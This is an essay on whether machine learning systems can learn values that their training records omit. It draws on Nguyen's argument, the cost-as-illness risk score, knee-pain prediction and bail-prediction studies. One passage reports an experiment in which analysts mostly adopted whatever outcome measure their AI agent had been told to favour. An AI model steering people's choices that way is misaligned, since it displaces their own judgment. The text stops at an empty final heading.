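# Whether AI can learn human values that its training data was never designed to record

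## What datasets record, and the argument that values get left out

In machine learning, engineers have a program find patterns in records of past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of those records first served another purpose, such as billing for hospital care, managing court cases or counting clicks on a website. Whoever set up a record decided what to write down, which categories to use and what answers people could give. Scholars disagree about how much a system can learn from such records about values that nobody wrote down.

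In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls talking with machine learning researchers who were building an AI to make "good art". He asked one of them how they had turned "good art" into something a computer could learn from, and learned that they had used Netflix data on engagement hours, or how long people kept watching. Nguyen objected that art can move people or teach them something, and that hours of viewing might track addictiveness more than either. The researchers replied that if anyone showed them a large dataset with a better measure of good art, they would use it. Most of the essay explains why Nguyen thinks such a dataset will very probably never exist.

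### Targets, preferences and values

Training a system means adjusting its internal numbers, over many examples, until its outputs come close to the recorded answers. The recorded quantity that it learns to predict is its target, or label. In the Netflix case, the target was hours of viewing. It was also a proxy, which is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the thing people care about. A language model is a system trained to predict text, so its first target is the next piece of text in what people have written. Developers often train it further to answer questions, commonly with preference data, which are records of which of two or more AI responses a rater judged better.

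A preference is a ranking of options, which a person shows by choosing or states in an answer. Suppose a woman watches a crime series until two in the morning with a documentary next in her queue. An observer can infer from what she did that she prefers the series to the documentary, which is called a revealed preference. The next day she may say that she wishes she had gone to bed. If she stands by that on reflection, it is her endorsed preference. Her values are what she considers important, including reasons that no single choice shows. Perhaps she wants to be patient with her children at breakfast, or thinks that a good film should teach her something. Many different values could lead to the same night of viewing, and engagement hours record only the revealed preference.

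### Nguyen's argument

Nguyen wrote mainly for policymakers, and AI comes in toward the end, but the reasoning that leads there runs roughly as follows.

1. An institution that collects data on a large scale needs a procedure that interchangeable people can carry out with about the same results, and it needs output that strangers can read.
2. A procedure like that has to drop whatever takes shared history or expert judgment to see.
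3. To add the entries up, the institution must fix its categories in advance, and whoever fixes them does so for some purpose. Differences that don't matter for that purpose vanish inside a category.
4. Engineers can train a system only toward something that a large dataset already marks as success or failure.
5. Much of what people value takes context to recognize, or matters little to the institutions that keep the records.
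6. So a system trained on large datasets will aim at what institutions found easy to record, and many values will be missing from its aim.

Nguyen illustrates the first two steps with an example from his own classroom. Every student essay gets paragraphs of written comments and a letter grade. The comments can be tailored to the student, so a future journalist might get feedback on prose and a nursing student on how an ethical theory applies on a ward. They can also draw on months of shared conversation. The letter grade does neither, but a registrar can average it with thousands of others and a law school can read it at a glance.

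Nguyen credits the idea to the historian Theodore Porter. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance", a form of knowledge that suits audiences far outside any close-knit group. Porter attributes institutions' strong desire for it mostly to distrust. In 1936 a United States flood control act required the Army Corps of Engineers to show that a project's benefits exceeded its costs. Utilities and railroads that disliked public dams and canals attacked the Corps's figures in Congress. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency used different methods to assess the same dam, got contradictory results and fought for more than a decade. Officials moved to uniform rules because nobody would accept anyone else's judgment.

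This makes the researchers' offer to use a better dataset seem harder to take up than it sounds. Thin records survive partly because outsiders can check them. Nguyen gives a similar example from the sociologist Jennifer Lena. When Congress worried about nepotism in the National Endowment for the Arts, it replaced expert opinion with ticket sales. Ticket sales are a poor measure of art, but decisions based on them are hard to attack as favoritism, and Nguyen grants that such metrics are a powerful tool against corruption. A richer record of good art would have to overcome the same suspicion of favoritism.

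Nguyen's third step draws on the International Classification of Diseases, the worldwide scheme for coding illness and causes of death, and on its best-known critical history, by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. The edition they examined had separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. Falls in the natural world had two categories, one for cliffs and an "other fall" category that included embankments, haystacks and trees. The designers evidently had city accidents in mind more than farm ones.

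Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, hold that every category unavoidably favors some point of view over another. Sometimes the reason is only a lack of space on paper, as when the original disease classification had about 200 diseases because that was how many would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Star and Bowker (1998), in *Introduction*, noted that a list of every term used by medical staff around the world would be unwieldy, so physicians could only ever work with a much shorter one.

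Categories do change. The NHS's *External causes of morbidity and mortality* lists a separate code for falls from trees in the tenth revision. Haystacks are still in a leftover category, along with wells and cherry pickers, and falls from a toilet are now in another. A committee can split a category if it has a reason to, but it can't go back and split the old entries, and a system trained on decades of records learns from those too.

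### Student success

The fourth step of Nguyen's argument concerns AI itself, with an example from *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021). Many universities train models on the records of past students to predict "student success", then use the predictions to decide whom to admit or support. Somebody first has to define success. Fazelpour and Danks list grades, the respect of fellow students, employer prestige and salary after graduation as possible targets. They add that a university may want such a model in order to help students, lose less money on dropouts, raise its reputation or get more government funding. Nguyen objects that administrators pick the target, so they choose graduation or dropout rates and leave out mental health and friendships. Nguyen repeats the argument in *The Score* (2026). According to the University of Utah's summary, a model that optimizes for graduation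 doesn't capture growth in curiosity, reflectiveness or creativity, or a student's sense of community.

Education Week (2024) reported on a study with a typical target: whether a student finishes a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. Hadis Anahideh, an industrial engineer, and her colleagues used federal data on Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 and later entered four-year degree programs. They had several models predict who would finish in that time and compared the predictions with what happened. Under this definition, a student who took nine years counted as a failure, as did one who left after two years for work she loved.

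Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, looked for unfair errors in models that predict whether students will graduate. They write that these models can underestimate Black and Hispanic students, predicting failure for some who go on to graduate. Researchers can detect this error because the data records who graduated, and they can reduce it by building corrections into the training. But comparing predictions with graduations can't show how much graduation differs from what the students wanted out of college, and even a model that was perfectly accurate for every group would leave that difference unchanged.

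Fazelpour and Danks call part of this problem an "omitted payoff", an outcome that matters to the decision-maker but is missing from the prediction target. Their example is a university that predicts which individuals are at risk of low grades and helps them one at a time, while the prediction leaves out its aims for the student body as a whole, such as diversity. The term covers only what the decision-maker cares about. If the administrators don't care whether students become more curious, curiosity isn't an omitted payoff, even if the students mind its absence a good deal.

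Step 4 also looks like the most dated part of the argument. It fits tools that predict a single outcome but fits language models less well, since their initial training needs only text, with no column marking success or failure. People write a lot about curiosity and friendship, so a language model might pick up a value that nobody made into a target. The difficulty returns when developers want the model to act on that value, because they then need preference data or some other signal of what counts as better, and somebody has to choose what that signal records.

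### Four ways for a value to be missing

"Left out of the data" covers several situations, and the chances of getting the value back differ between them.

Most college files contain no measure of curiosity, not even an inaccurate one. An AI could recover it, if at all, only from other information in the file that happens to vary with it.

Somebody observed the fall from the haystack, but the form grouped it with similar accidents in a coarse category. That detail is more likely to be recoverable than one nobody observed, because the disease classification also has codes for where an accident happened and what the person was doing. An "other fall" on a farm is more likely to have been from a haystack than one in an office.

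A proxy is harder to notice than missing data, because the column is full of numbers that seem to measure the right thing. Engagement hours were a proxy for good art, and in a better-known case, a health score used medical bills as a proxy for illness. Sometimes the proxy even moves in the wrong direction. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on efforts against sex trafficking, which governments judged by the conviction rate of traffickers. Reducing poverty tends to reduce trafficking, which leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a country that reduced poverty would look as if it were failing. A system that learned to predict convictions more accurately would not correct this mistake.

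Some forms don't offer the answer a person would have given. Bowker and Star recount that until a federal directive of 1997, routine United States data collection did not let people choose more than one race. Someone with a Black mother and a white father had to tick one box or be put in a leftover category, and the data did not show that the choice had been forced. (Several civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared it would blur distinctions that mattered for policy.) Surveys of moral opinion can also omit the option that matches what a respondent believes, and the answers will still add up to neat percentages.

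### Traces

Nguyen's conclusion is about what systems aim at, and it does not imply that the data lacks information about unrecorded values. A critic's best objection is that an unrecorded value may have affected what the dataset does record.

Fazelpour and Danks give the clearest evidence that a model can learn an attribute its data doesn't record, although they offer it as a warning. Developers who want a model to ignore race sometimes delete race from its training data. This almost never works, because home zip codes in the United States and other variables correlate with race, so the deleted attribute remains "redundantly encoded" in what is left. A model may likewise pick up curiosity from data that never recorded it. A student whose curiosity is growing might take a course far from her major, or borrow books that no syllabus mentions.

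Analysts can check whether a dataset carries traces of race, because race is recorded in other files and they know what to look for. They can't check for curiosity this way, because no file records it. Any traces of it also come from records that people shaped for a purpose. Bowker and Star describe an academic who met with her psychoanalyst each year to decide which diagnosis to put on her insurance form. It had to be serious enough for the insurer to pay but harmless if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive, which they thought no university would ever hold against anyone. A system trained on many such forms might learn more about what insurers cover than about the patients.

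Some people leave no trace in a dataset. *Critique and Contribute* (Neff, Tanweer and colleagues, 2017) draws on years of observing data scientists at work, including a team that wanted to use a transit agency's fare-card records to study whether services were fair to different communities. The system, one researcher said, "was designed as a payment system, not a data system". It held nothing on riders who paid cash, and the team realized that poorer riders might be the most likely to do so. The team spotted the gap themselves and tried to tell agencies who was missing, which counts a little against the critics of data, who can make practitioners sound naive.

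Even a good trace needs interpretation. A student who stops taking unusual electives may have lost interest, or may have taken a night job. To decide which of her choices express her values and which are mistakes or the effect of pressure, an analyst needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a mistake or a good reason. Observation alone cannot supply that premise, and there is a proof that behavior alone does not determine a person's goals. The traces reply therefore shows that values can be recovered in some cases, but not how often.

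### Replies to Nguyen

The education writer Stephen Downes accepts that context and point of view matter but thinks Nguyen has defined data too narrowly. Downes says the trade-off between portability and nuance holds for data aggregated from many people in many contexts, but that looking at one person in one context restores the nuance. On categories, Downes would collect all types of data and look for patterns in them rather than classes.

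The point about one person seems right. A tutor's notes on a single student over three years are data, and they can hold nearly everything that a letter grade omits. The advice to collect everything is less convincing, since "all types of data" in practice means the types that some device or form already captures, and finding patterns in the fare-card records would not add the riders who paid cash. A developer who pools the notes of ten thousand tutors to train one system also faces step 1 again, unless the system can use the notes as they are.

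Nguyen describes a grade database with a small blank box for remarks. The school stores the remarks but in effect ignores them, because free text can't be added up. Ten years ago, AI could not have done much with them either. Language models can read them, but only what the professor typed. The writer Michael Garfield, responding to *The Score*, claims that these models can translate between perspectives and tie general knowledge back to the details of one person's life. If so, they weaken the link between large scale and lost context, on which step 2 of the argument depends.

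*The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), another response to Nguyen's essay, was written by a researcher at the Rockefeller University and appeared in the same magazine as the essay. It largely agrees with Nguyen but insists that some arbitrary lines are necessary. The law needs a voting age, even though some 15-year-olds are responsible and some 45-year-olds are foolish. The response then blames the drive to quantify on databases, which must turn everything into ones and zeros, and on an Anglo-American habit of prizing what people can measure. The point about databases is weaker, because a computer stores a love letter in ones and zeros as faithfully as a grade. Nguyen's own blank box shows that the loss can come after storage, when someone adds up the columns.

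### What would decide it

A result in information theory helps to say what the two sides disagree about. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how well any system could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Write $M$ for the meaning, $U$ for the words and $C$ for the context, which is everything else that speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the words are known splits in two:

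$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is what stays unclear even to someone who was there. The second is what the context would have cleared up and the words alone cannot. Cheng and Cotterell then prove a ceiling on $p$, the probability of recovering the right meaning from any representation of the words:

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

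Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible meanings, and $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, which is never more than one bit. The formula doesn't include the amount of training text, so more text can't raise the ceiling. Tests on artificial languages, color descriptions and Mandarin sentences that leave out the pronoun supported the theory.

The proof is about speech, but its inequality holds for any hidden quantity with a finite number of values and any record of it. Let $M$ be a student's reason for leaving college and $U$ the registrar's entry. If the entry leaves two reasons equally likely, no system will name the right one more than half the time, however many such entries it has learned from. Adding context to the record, which is roughly what Downes proposes, raises that limit. The size of the second term for a given value and record remains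 in dispute. Nguyen's examples suggest that it is often large, while the traces reply depends on it often being small when the record has enough columns.

Researchers could measure this. For student success, they would need to find out what a few hundred students valued about college without relying on the college's records, say through long interviews with people who knew them, followed by a second conversation to see which answers the students stood by. They would keep those findings out of the training data and test whether a system trained on the college's ordinary records could predict them better than graduation alone does. The most informative cases would be students who graduated but felt they had wasted four years, and students who left and didn't regret it. If the predictions kept improving as the researchers added more records of the usual kind, that would favor the traces reply.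 If they leveled off and improved again only when the researchers added context the college had never collected, that would favor Nguyen. Leveling off alone would be weak evidence, since the learning method might be the cause.

The interviews are the weak point of any such test, because somebody has to interpret them. *Values in the Wild* (2025), which used Anthropic's Claude models to identify the values expressed in conversations between Claude and its users, acknowledges that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversation data alone. Interviewers who know the students would do better, but two of them might still disagree about what a student cares about, and such disagreement would limit the test's precision. Results might also differ between values, such as curiosity and friendship, or between colleges' files. Passing the test would show only that a system could recover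 the value. If the college kept training the system to raise the graduation rate, it would have no reason to act on that value.

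## Medical bills used to measure illness

Health care comes close to providing such a test, because American hospitals keep two kinds of records on each patient. Insurance claims list every visit, test and prescription so that insurers will pay for them. The medical record holds diagnoses and test results so that the next doctor knows what is wrong. Researchers can train a model on the claims and check it against the medical record. The best-known case is a commercial risk score that hospitals were already using to choose patients for extra help.

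### What the score was for

High-risk care management programs give patients with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor got a summary of the case and was asked to consider enrollment.

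Ideally the hospital would choose the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Insurance claims don't record need either, so the developers trained the score to predict a patient's total medical spending over the next year. Its inputs came from the previous year's claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race.

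Spending seemed a reasonable proxy for illness. Sicker people cost more on average, the programs were partly meant to save money, and claims data already existed for every insured patient. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

In an invented example, two 60-year-old men have equally advanced diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. One lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave. Last year he saw his doctors ten times and filled every prescription, and his bills came to $7,500. The other drives an hour each way to see a doctor and loses a day's pay when he goes. He went twice, let half his prescriptions lapse and visited the emergency room once, and his bills came to $5,700. If neither man's habits change, a good model of next year's costs will predict about the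 same amounts. A program that provides an extra nurse to patients with predicted costs above $6,500 will accept only the first man, who already sees his doctors regularly.

The model predicts cost correctly, and more data would not fix the problem. A simpler model given only the two men's diagnoses would have scored them equally. Adding their visits and travel times improves the cost prediction but makes the ranking by illness less accurate.

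### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues looked for this pattern among primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. For each patient they had the score, the data used to calculate it, later medical costs and the medical record.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

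The score looked fair when measured against costs, though. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer bills for specialists and surgery and more for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference in this sample. The researchers suggest transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own bias as possible causes, but they could not separate these with their data.

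The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation. Of the patients with scores above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above this cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The gap between the two percentages measures how far the score was from treating equally ill patients equally. No model achieved the second percentage, and a model would struggle to, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

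### Changing the target

The same team trained three models of their own on the same inputs, again without race, and varied only the target. They then looked at the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
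| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients it ranked as highest-risk. It also identified fewer expensive patients, so a health system that only wanted to anticipate large bills would have reason to keep predicting cost.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept the score's inputs but changed its target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

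This is good evidence for the reply that unrecorded things leave traces. The manufacturer's inputs already held enough information about illness, though training on the old target did not teach the model to rank patients by it. But the model needed a measure of health to train on before it could use that information, as Nguyen's argument would predict.

Doctors did not close the gap on their own, even though they could see the charts of the patients they referred. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

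In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the case with artificial patient records that the original team had generated from the real ones. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the observed average of 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for a large group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too many for healthier patients. About half of the Black patients' records were in the underestimated group, compared with a third of the White patients' records, and within that group the score underestimated Black patients by more. A model trained on illness removed most of the racial gap.

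Modenesi and colleagues also found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which an audit of race alone would have missed.

A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. Black patients in the 2019 study were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so they probably had fewer chances to be diagnosed. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap in health was wider than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses would repeat part of the original error. The count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, and it doesn't measure pain.

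### Asking patients about their knees

In a 2021 study, Emma Pierson and her colleagues used patients' own reports of pain as the target. Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but Pierson's team suspected that the grade was missing something inside the knee.

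The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. A publicly funded research project had also asked these people how much their knees hurt during various activities. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the patient's pain score instead of the doctor's grade, and tested it on X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same doctor's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network, so the grade explained 9% of the gap and the network explained 43%. The network also explained more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grade did.

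In this case the picture contained the missing information, but the grade left it out, much as the "other fall" category left out the haystack. The result depended on the patients in the training data as well as the target. The original network explained about 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grade did, but when the team retrained it without any Black patients, it explained only 2.3 times as much.

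Still, the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. The team could not tell which features of the knee it was using, so it may have relied on a shortcut. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health showed that models trained on the same X-ray collection could "predict" whether people drank beer or avoided refried beans, even though knees show neither. Pierson's team had checked for some shortcuts. Their score still predicted pain among patients of the same race and social background, and they found no sign that it depended on flaws in the images or on one recruitment site. Those checks are reassuring, but a test on patients from an independent collection would be stronger evidence.

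Few groups have run tests of that kind on knee models. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that 97% trained their models on this one collection and only 27% tested them on outside data. Eight of the studies predicted surgery, and two predicted only worsening symptoms. The surgery models looked the most accurate, but surgery also reflects patients' access to care, according to the review. As with medical bills, the easiest target to predict depended on who got treated.

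### Why cost remains a common target

Recent papers on health prediction routinely cite the cost score as a mistake to avoid. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) sensibly argues that predicted spending can help an insurer set prices, but on its own may be a poor way to find people who would benefit from more care.

Developers don't always make that distinction. In October 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade publication, reported on a new AI risk score for health plans. Part of the evidence for it was that members in its high-risk group cost an average of $31,078 a year, against $22,219 for the high-risk group of a standard Medicare model. The article suggested that such tools could identify patients who need early intervention. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have passed the same test, since it was good at finding expensive patients.

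*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) helps explain the habit. The data scientists in that study built targets from whatever limited data they had, and many knew the results were imperfect. They weighed validity against accuracy, simplicity and the resources a project would need. Medical cost does well on all of these except validity.

Language models may soon make many of these choices. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for several settings, including a care program based on the artificial patient records. They tested whether the models accounted for the effect of enrollment on a patient's later bills, a separate problem from confusing cost with illness. Because of this effect, a care program choosing whom to enroll should predict what patients would cost without enrollment. *Ground(less) Truth*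 (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that treatment can raise costs while improving health, so an effective program could make its patients look sicker. Without a hint, none of 180 responses from the older models handled the effect of enrollment correctly, and only 3 of 150 from the newer ones did. When the newer models were given a plain description of how enrollment affects costs and how the program would use the predictions, 99% of their responses were correct.

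Zhang and Coston supplied cost as the outcome and left the problem of proxies to later research. Their results therefore don't show whether a language model would object to using cost if someone asked it to find the sickest patients. They cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor. If hospital analysts behave similarly, the outcome measure that a language model suggests by default will often be the one the hospital uses.

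### When nobody kept a better record

Both repairs depended on existing records of something closer to what mattered. Doctors had written down diagnoses to treat people, and a research project had asked about pain. Modenesi and colleagues say their audit worked "only because a better-aligned outcome was available". Without one, a hospital would probably not know that anything needed repair. An auditor with only the bills would have found that the score predicted bills about equally well for Black and White patients.

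Sometimes the solution is to collect the missing measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates things that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's true criminal behavior, from things that people could measure but haven't, such as detailed health needs. A modest sample might be enough to show that a target is bad. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on the cost case with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that it could identify the least biased of three targets. All three were already in the data, but a health system could interview a thousand patients to add a fourth.

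The measure used to check a model has to be independent of the one used to train it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, asks for a measure of need that comes from outside the model's own data and does not derive from the training target. A clinician should also be willing to defend it as tracking need rather than use of services. Its examples include deaths after discharge and nurses' ratings of how ill a patient is. By this standard, a hospital that switches its training target from cost to chronic conditions can no longer use chronic conditions to check the result.

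The care programs wanted to predict benefit, which is harder to record than illness. Nobody can observe the same patient over the same year both with and without the extra nurse, so no file contains that patient's benefit. A trial that enrolls people at random could estimate the average benefit for different kinds of patients. Without such evidence, even a model that measures illness perfectly relies on the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most, and some of them may be too ill for an extra nurse to help much.

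The patients may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. One might want to live as long as possible, while another would accept some risk to spend fewer days in clinics. The bills and the count of chronic conditions would not show this difference, so a hospital that wanted to respect it would have to ask patients what they prefer.

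## Bail decisions and the aims that court records omit

Hospitals broadly agree that a care program should find sick people, so researchers could check the cost score against diagnoses. A judge's decision is harder to check, because a judge may have several aims and the court file lists none of them.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge does not decide guilt at this hearing, but can release the defendant outright, set an amount of money that the defendant must post to go free, or order detention. Many states ask judges to consider both the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court and the risk of a new crime. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of failing to return. As written, that law made bail almost purely a prediction, and court records later showed whether released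 defendants returned.

### Predicting who will miss court

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained state records on 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and then received a release decision. They trained a model to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, using the current charge, criminal record (including missed court dates) and age, but not race. The model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

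Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions among the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk, and 56.3% of those missed a court date.

The researchers then simulated a policy that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the safest. At the judges' release rate, it produced 24.7% less "crime", the paper's shorthand for missed court dates in these New York results. Alternatively, it could jail 41.8% fewer people with no increase in crime. The figures in the 2018 journal version are nearly identical. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, where "crime" also included new arrests, the reductions were smaller, at 18.8% for crime and 24.5% for jailing.

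A 2020 reform in New York made most defendants ineligible for money bail and pretrial detention, according to *Deterrence Effects*, a working paper on the city's supervised release program. The simulation therefore describes bail rules that have since changed, but comparing a model with a judge raises the same problems elsewhere.

### Outcomes only for people whom judges released

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so court records don't show whether the people a judge detained would have appeared if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, since they learn whether people repay only when they approve the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites evidence that testing a credit model on approved applicants misstates its accuracy for everyone else.

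The simulation needed outcomes for detained defendants because it released some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues filled the gap by giving each one the outcome of released defendants with similar files. They give an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, the tattoos predict trouble, and judges jail every young defendant who has one. The young defendants who are released then have no tattoos, so a model trained on them would underestimate the risk of releasing young defendants with tattoos.

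In the Utah experiment behind *Triage Score* (2026), "released" means that the judge required no cash bail in that case. A "released" defendant may therefore have stayed in jail on other charges.

Court records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by considering what would happen if a policy jailed more of the people whom judges released, since someone in jail cannot miss court. Cases reached New York judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed an additional 6.6 percentage points of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If those extra detentions had followed the model's risk ranking, the drop would have been 20.1%.

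The researchers also tested a worst case by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The simulated policy still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates, so hidden information about risk is unlikely to explain the whole result. If missed court dates were all that mattered, the judges were ranking defendants badly.

### How a better prediction can be a worse decision

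Judges may also care about other things, in which case a comparison on one outcome can mislead. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias.

Suppose a judge wants people to return to court and also wants to avoid jailing anyone who is the only carer for a child. The file records missed court dates but not children. The judge's payoff is then a sum of a recorded and an unrecorded term:

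$$V = \underbrace{-F}_{\text{recorded}} + \underbrace{(-wK)}_{\text{unrecorded}}$$

Here $F$ is the number of missed court dates, $K$ is the number of sole carers in jail, and $w$ is how many missed court dates the judge would accept to keep one sole carer at home. In an invented group of 100 defendants, the judge jails 30, including 2 sole carers, and the 70 released miss 12 court dates. A model also jails 30, and the 70 it releases miss only 9 court dates. But it jails 8 sole carers, perhaps because people without child care often miss court.

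If $w$ is 1, the judge's choices score $-12 - 2 = -14$ and the model's choices score $-9 - 8 = -17$. Although the model does better by 3 on the recorded term, its total is 3 lower than the judge's. Its total is higher only if $w$ is below one half. An analyst with the court file would see only the 12 and the 9, and would conclude that the judge had made a mistake.

### Which aims the researchers could test

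Kleinberg and colleagues checked two aims that New York judges might plausibly have had besides preventing missed court dates.

One such aim was preventing serious crime. When the policy that ranked people by their risk of missing court released the same share of people as the judges did, it also cut new arrests by 11.1%, arrests for violent crime by 15% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. People who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be arrested again, so a judge who cared mostly about violence would still have done better with the model.

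The other aim was racial equity. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the people in jail under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the model. When the researchers stopped the policy from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage.

These are good tests, but the researchers could run them only because the records included race and later arrests. They acknowledge that the data had nothing on jobs or families. New York law let judges consider these only where they bore on risk. Some judges may have given them weight for their own sake, but reanalyzing the same records could not show whether they did.

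Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia as indirect evidence. Half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions matched the recommendations much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This is weak evidence, because an official guideline also gives a judge some protection from blame, and a judge who cares about families might follow it for that reason.

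### Departures from a judge's own habits

The same team trained another model to predict, from a defendant's file, whether the judge would jail that person. Its training data did not include who missed court. If judges were picking up useful information in the courtroom, this model should have done worse than they did, since it had only the file.

For the same 6.6-point increase in detention, following the judges' predicted decisions would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% under their actual decisions. This improvement over the judges' actual decisions is about a third as large as the risk model's. Averaging over many judges can't fully explain it, because models trained on a single judge's cases also beat the judges' actual decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance,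 was mostly noise.

Judges' departures from their usual decisions were noise for predicting missed court dates, but that doesn't show they were noise in every respect. If a judge releases a defendant because of her child, when he would normally jail someone with the same file, the test counts only whether she returns to court. It therefore can't distinguish mercy based on facts outside the file from the effect of a bad mood.

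In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone wouldn't make a judge look inaccurate. They measured accuracy by how often released defendants missed court or were arrested again. By that measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by overriding at random.

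The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They also beat a model of their own usual decisions, so the unrecorded information helped them. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Some of what the files omit seems to help with prediction, but most judges don't use it well. Angelova and colleagues looked for aims beyond the law by repeating the analysis for groups defined by race, age, education and severity of charge. The results were similar, but this check also covers only recorded information.

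### Young defendants in Virginia

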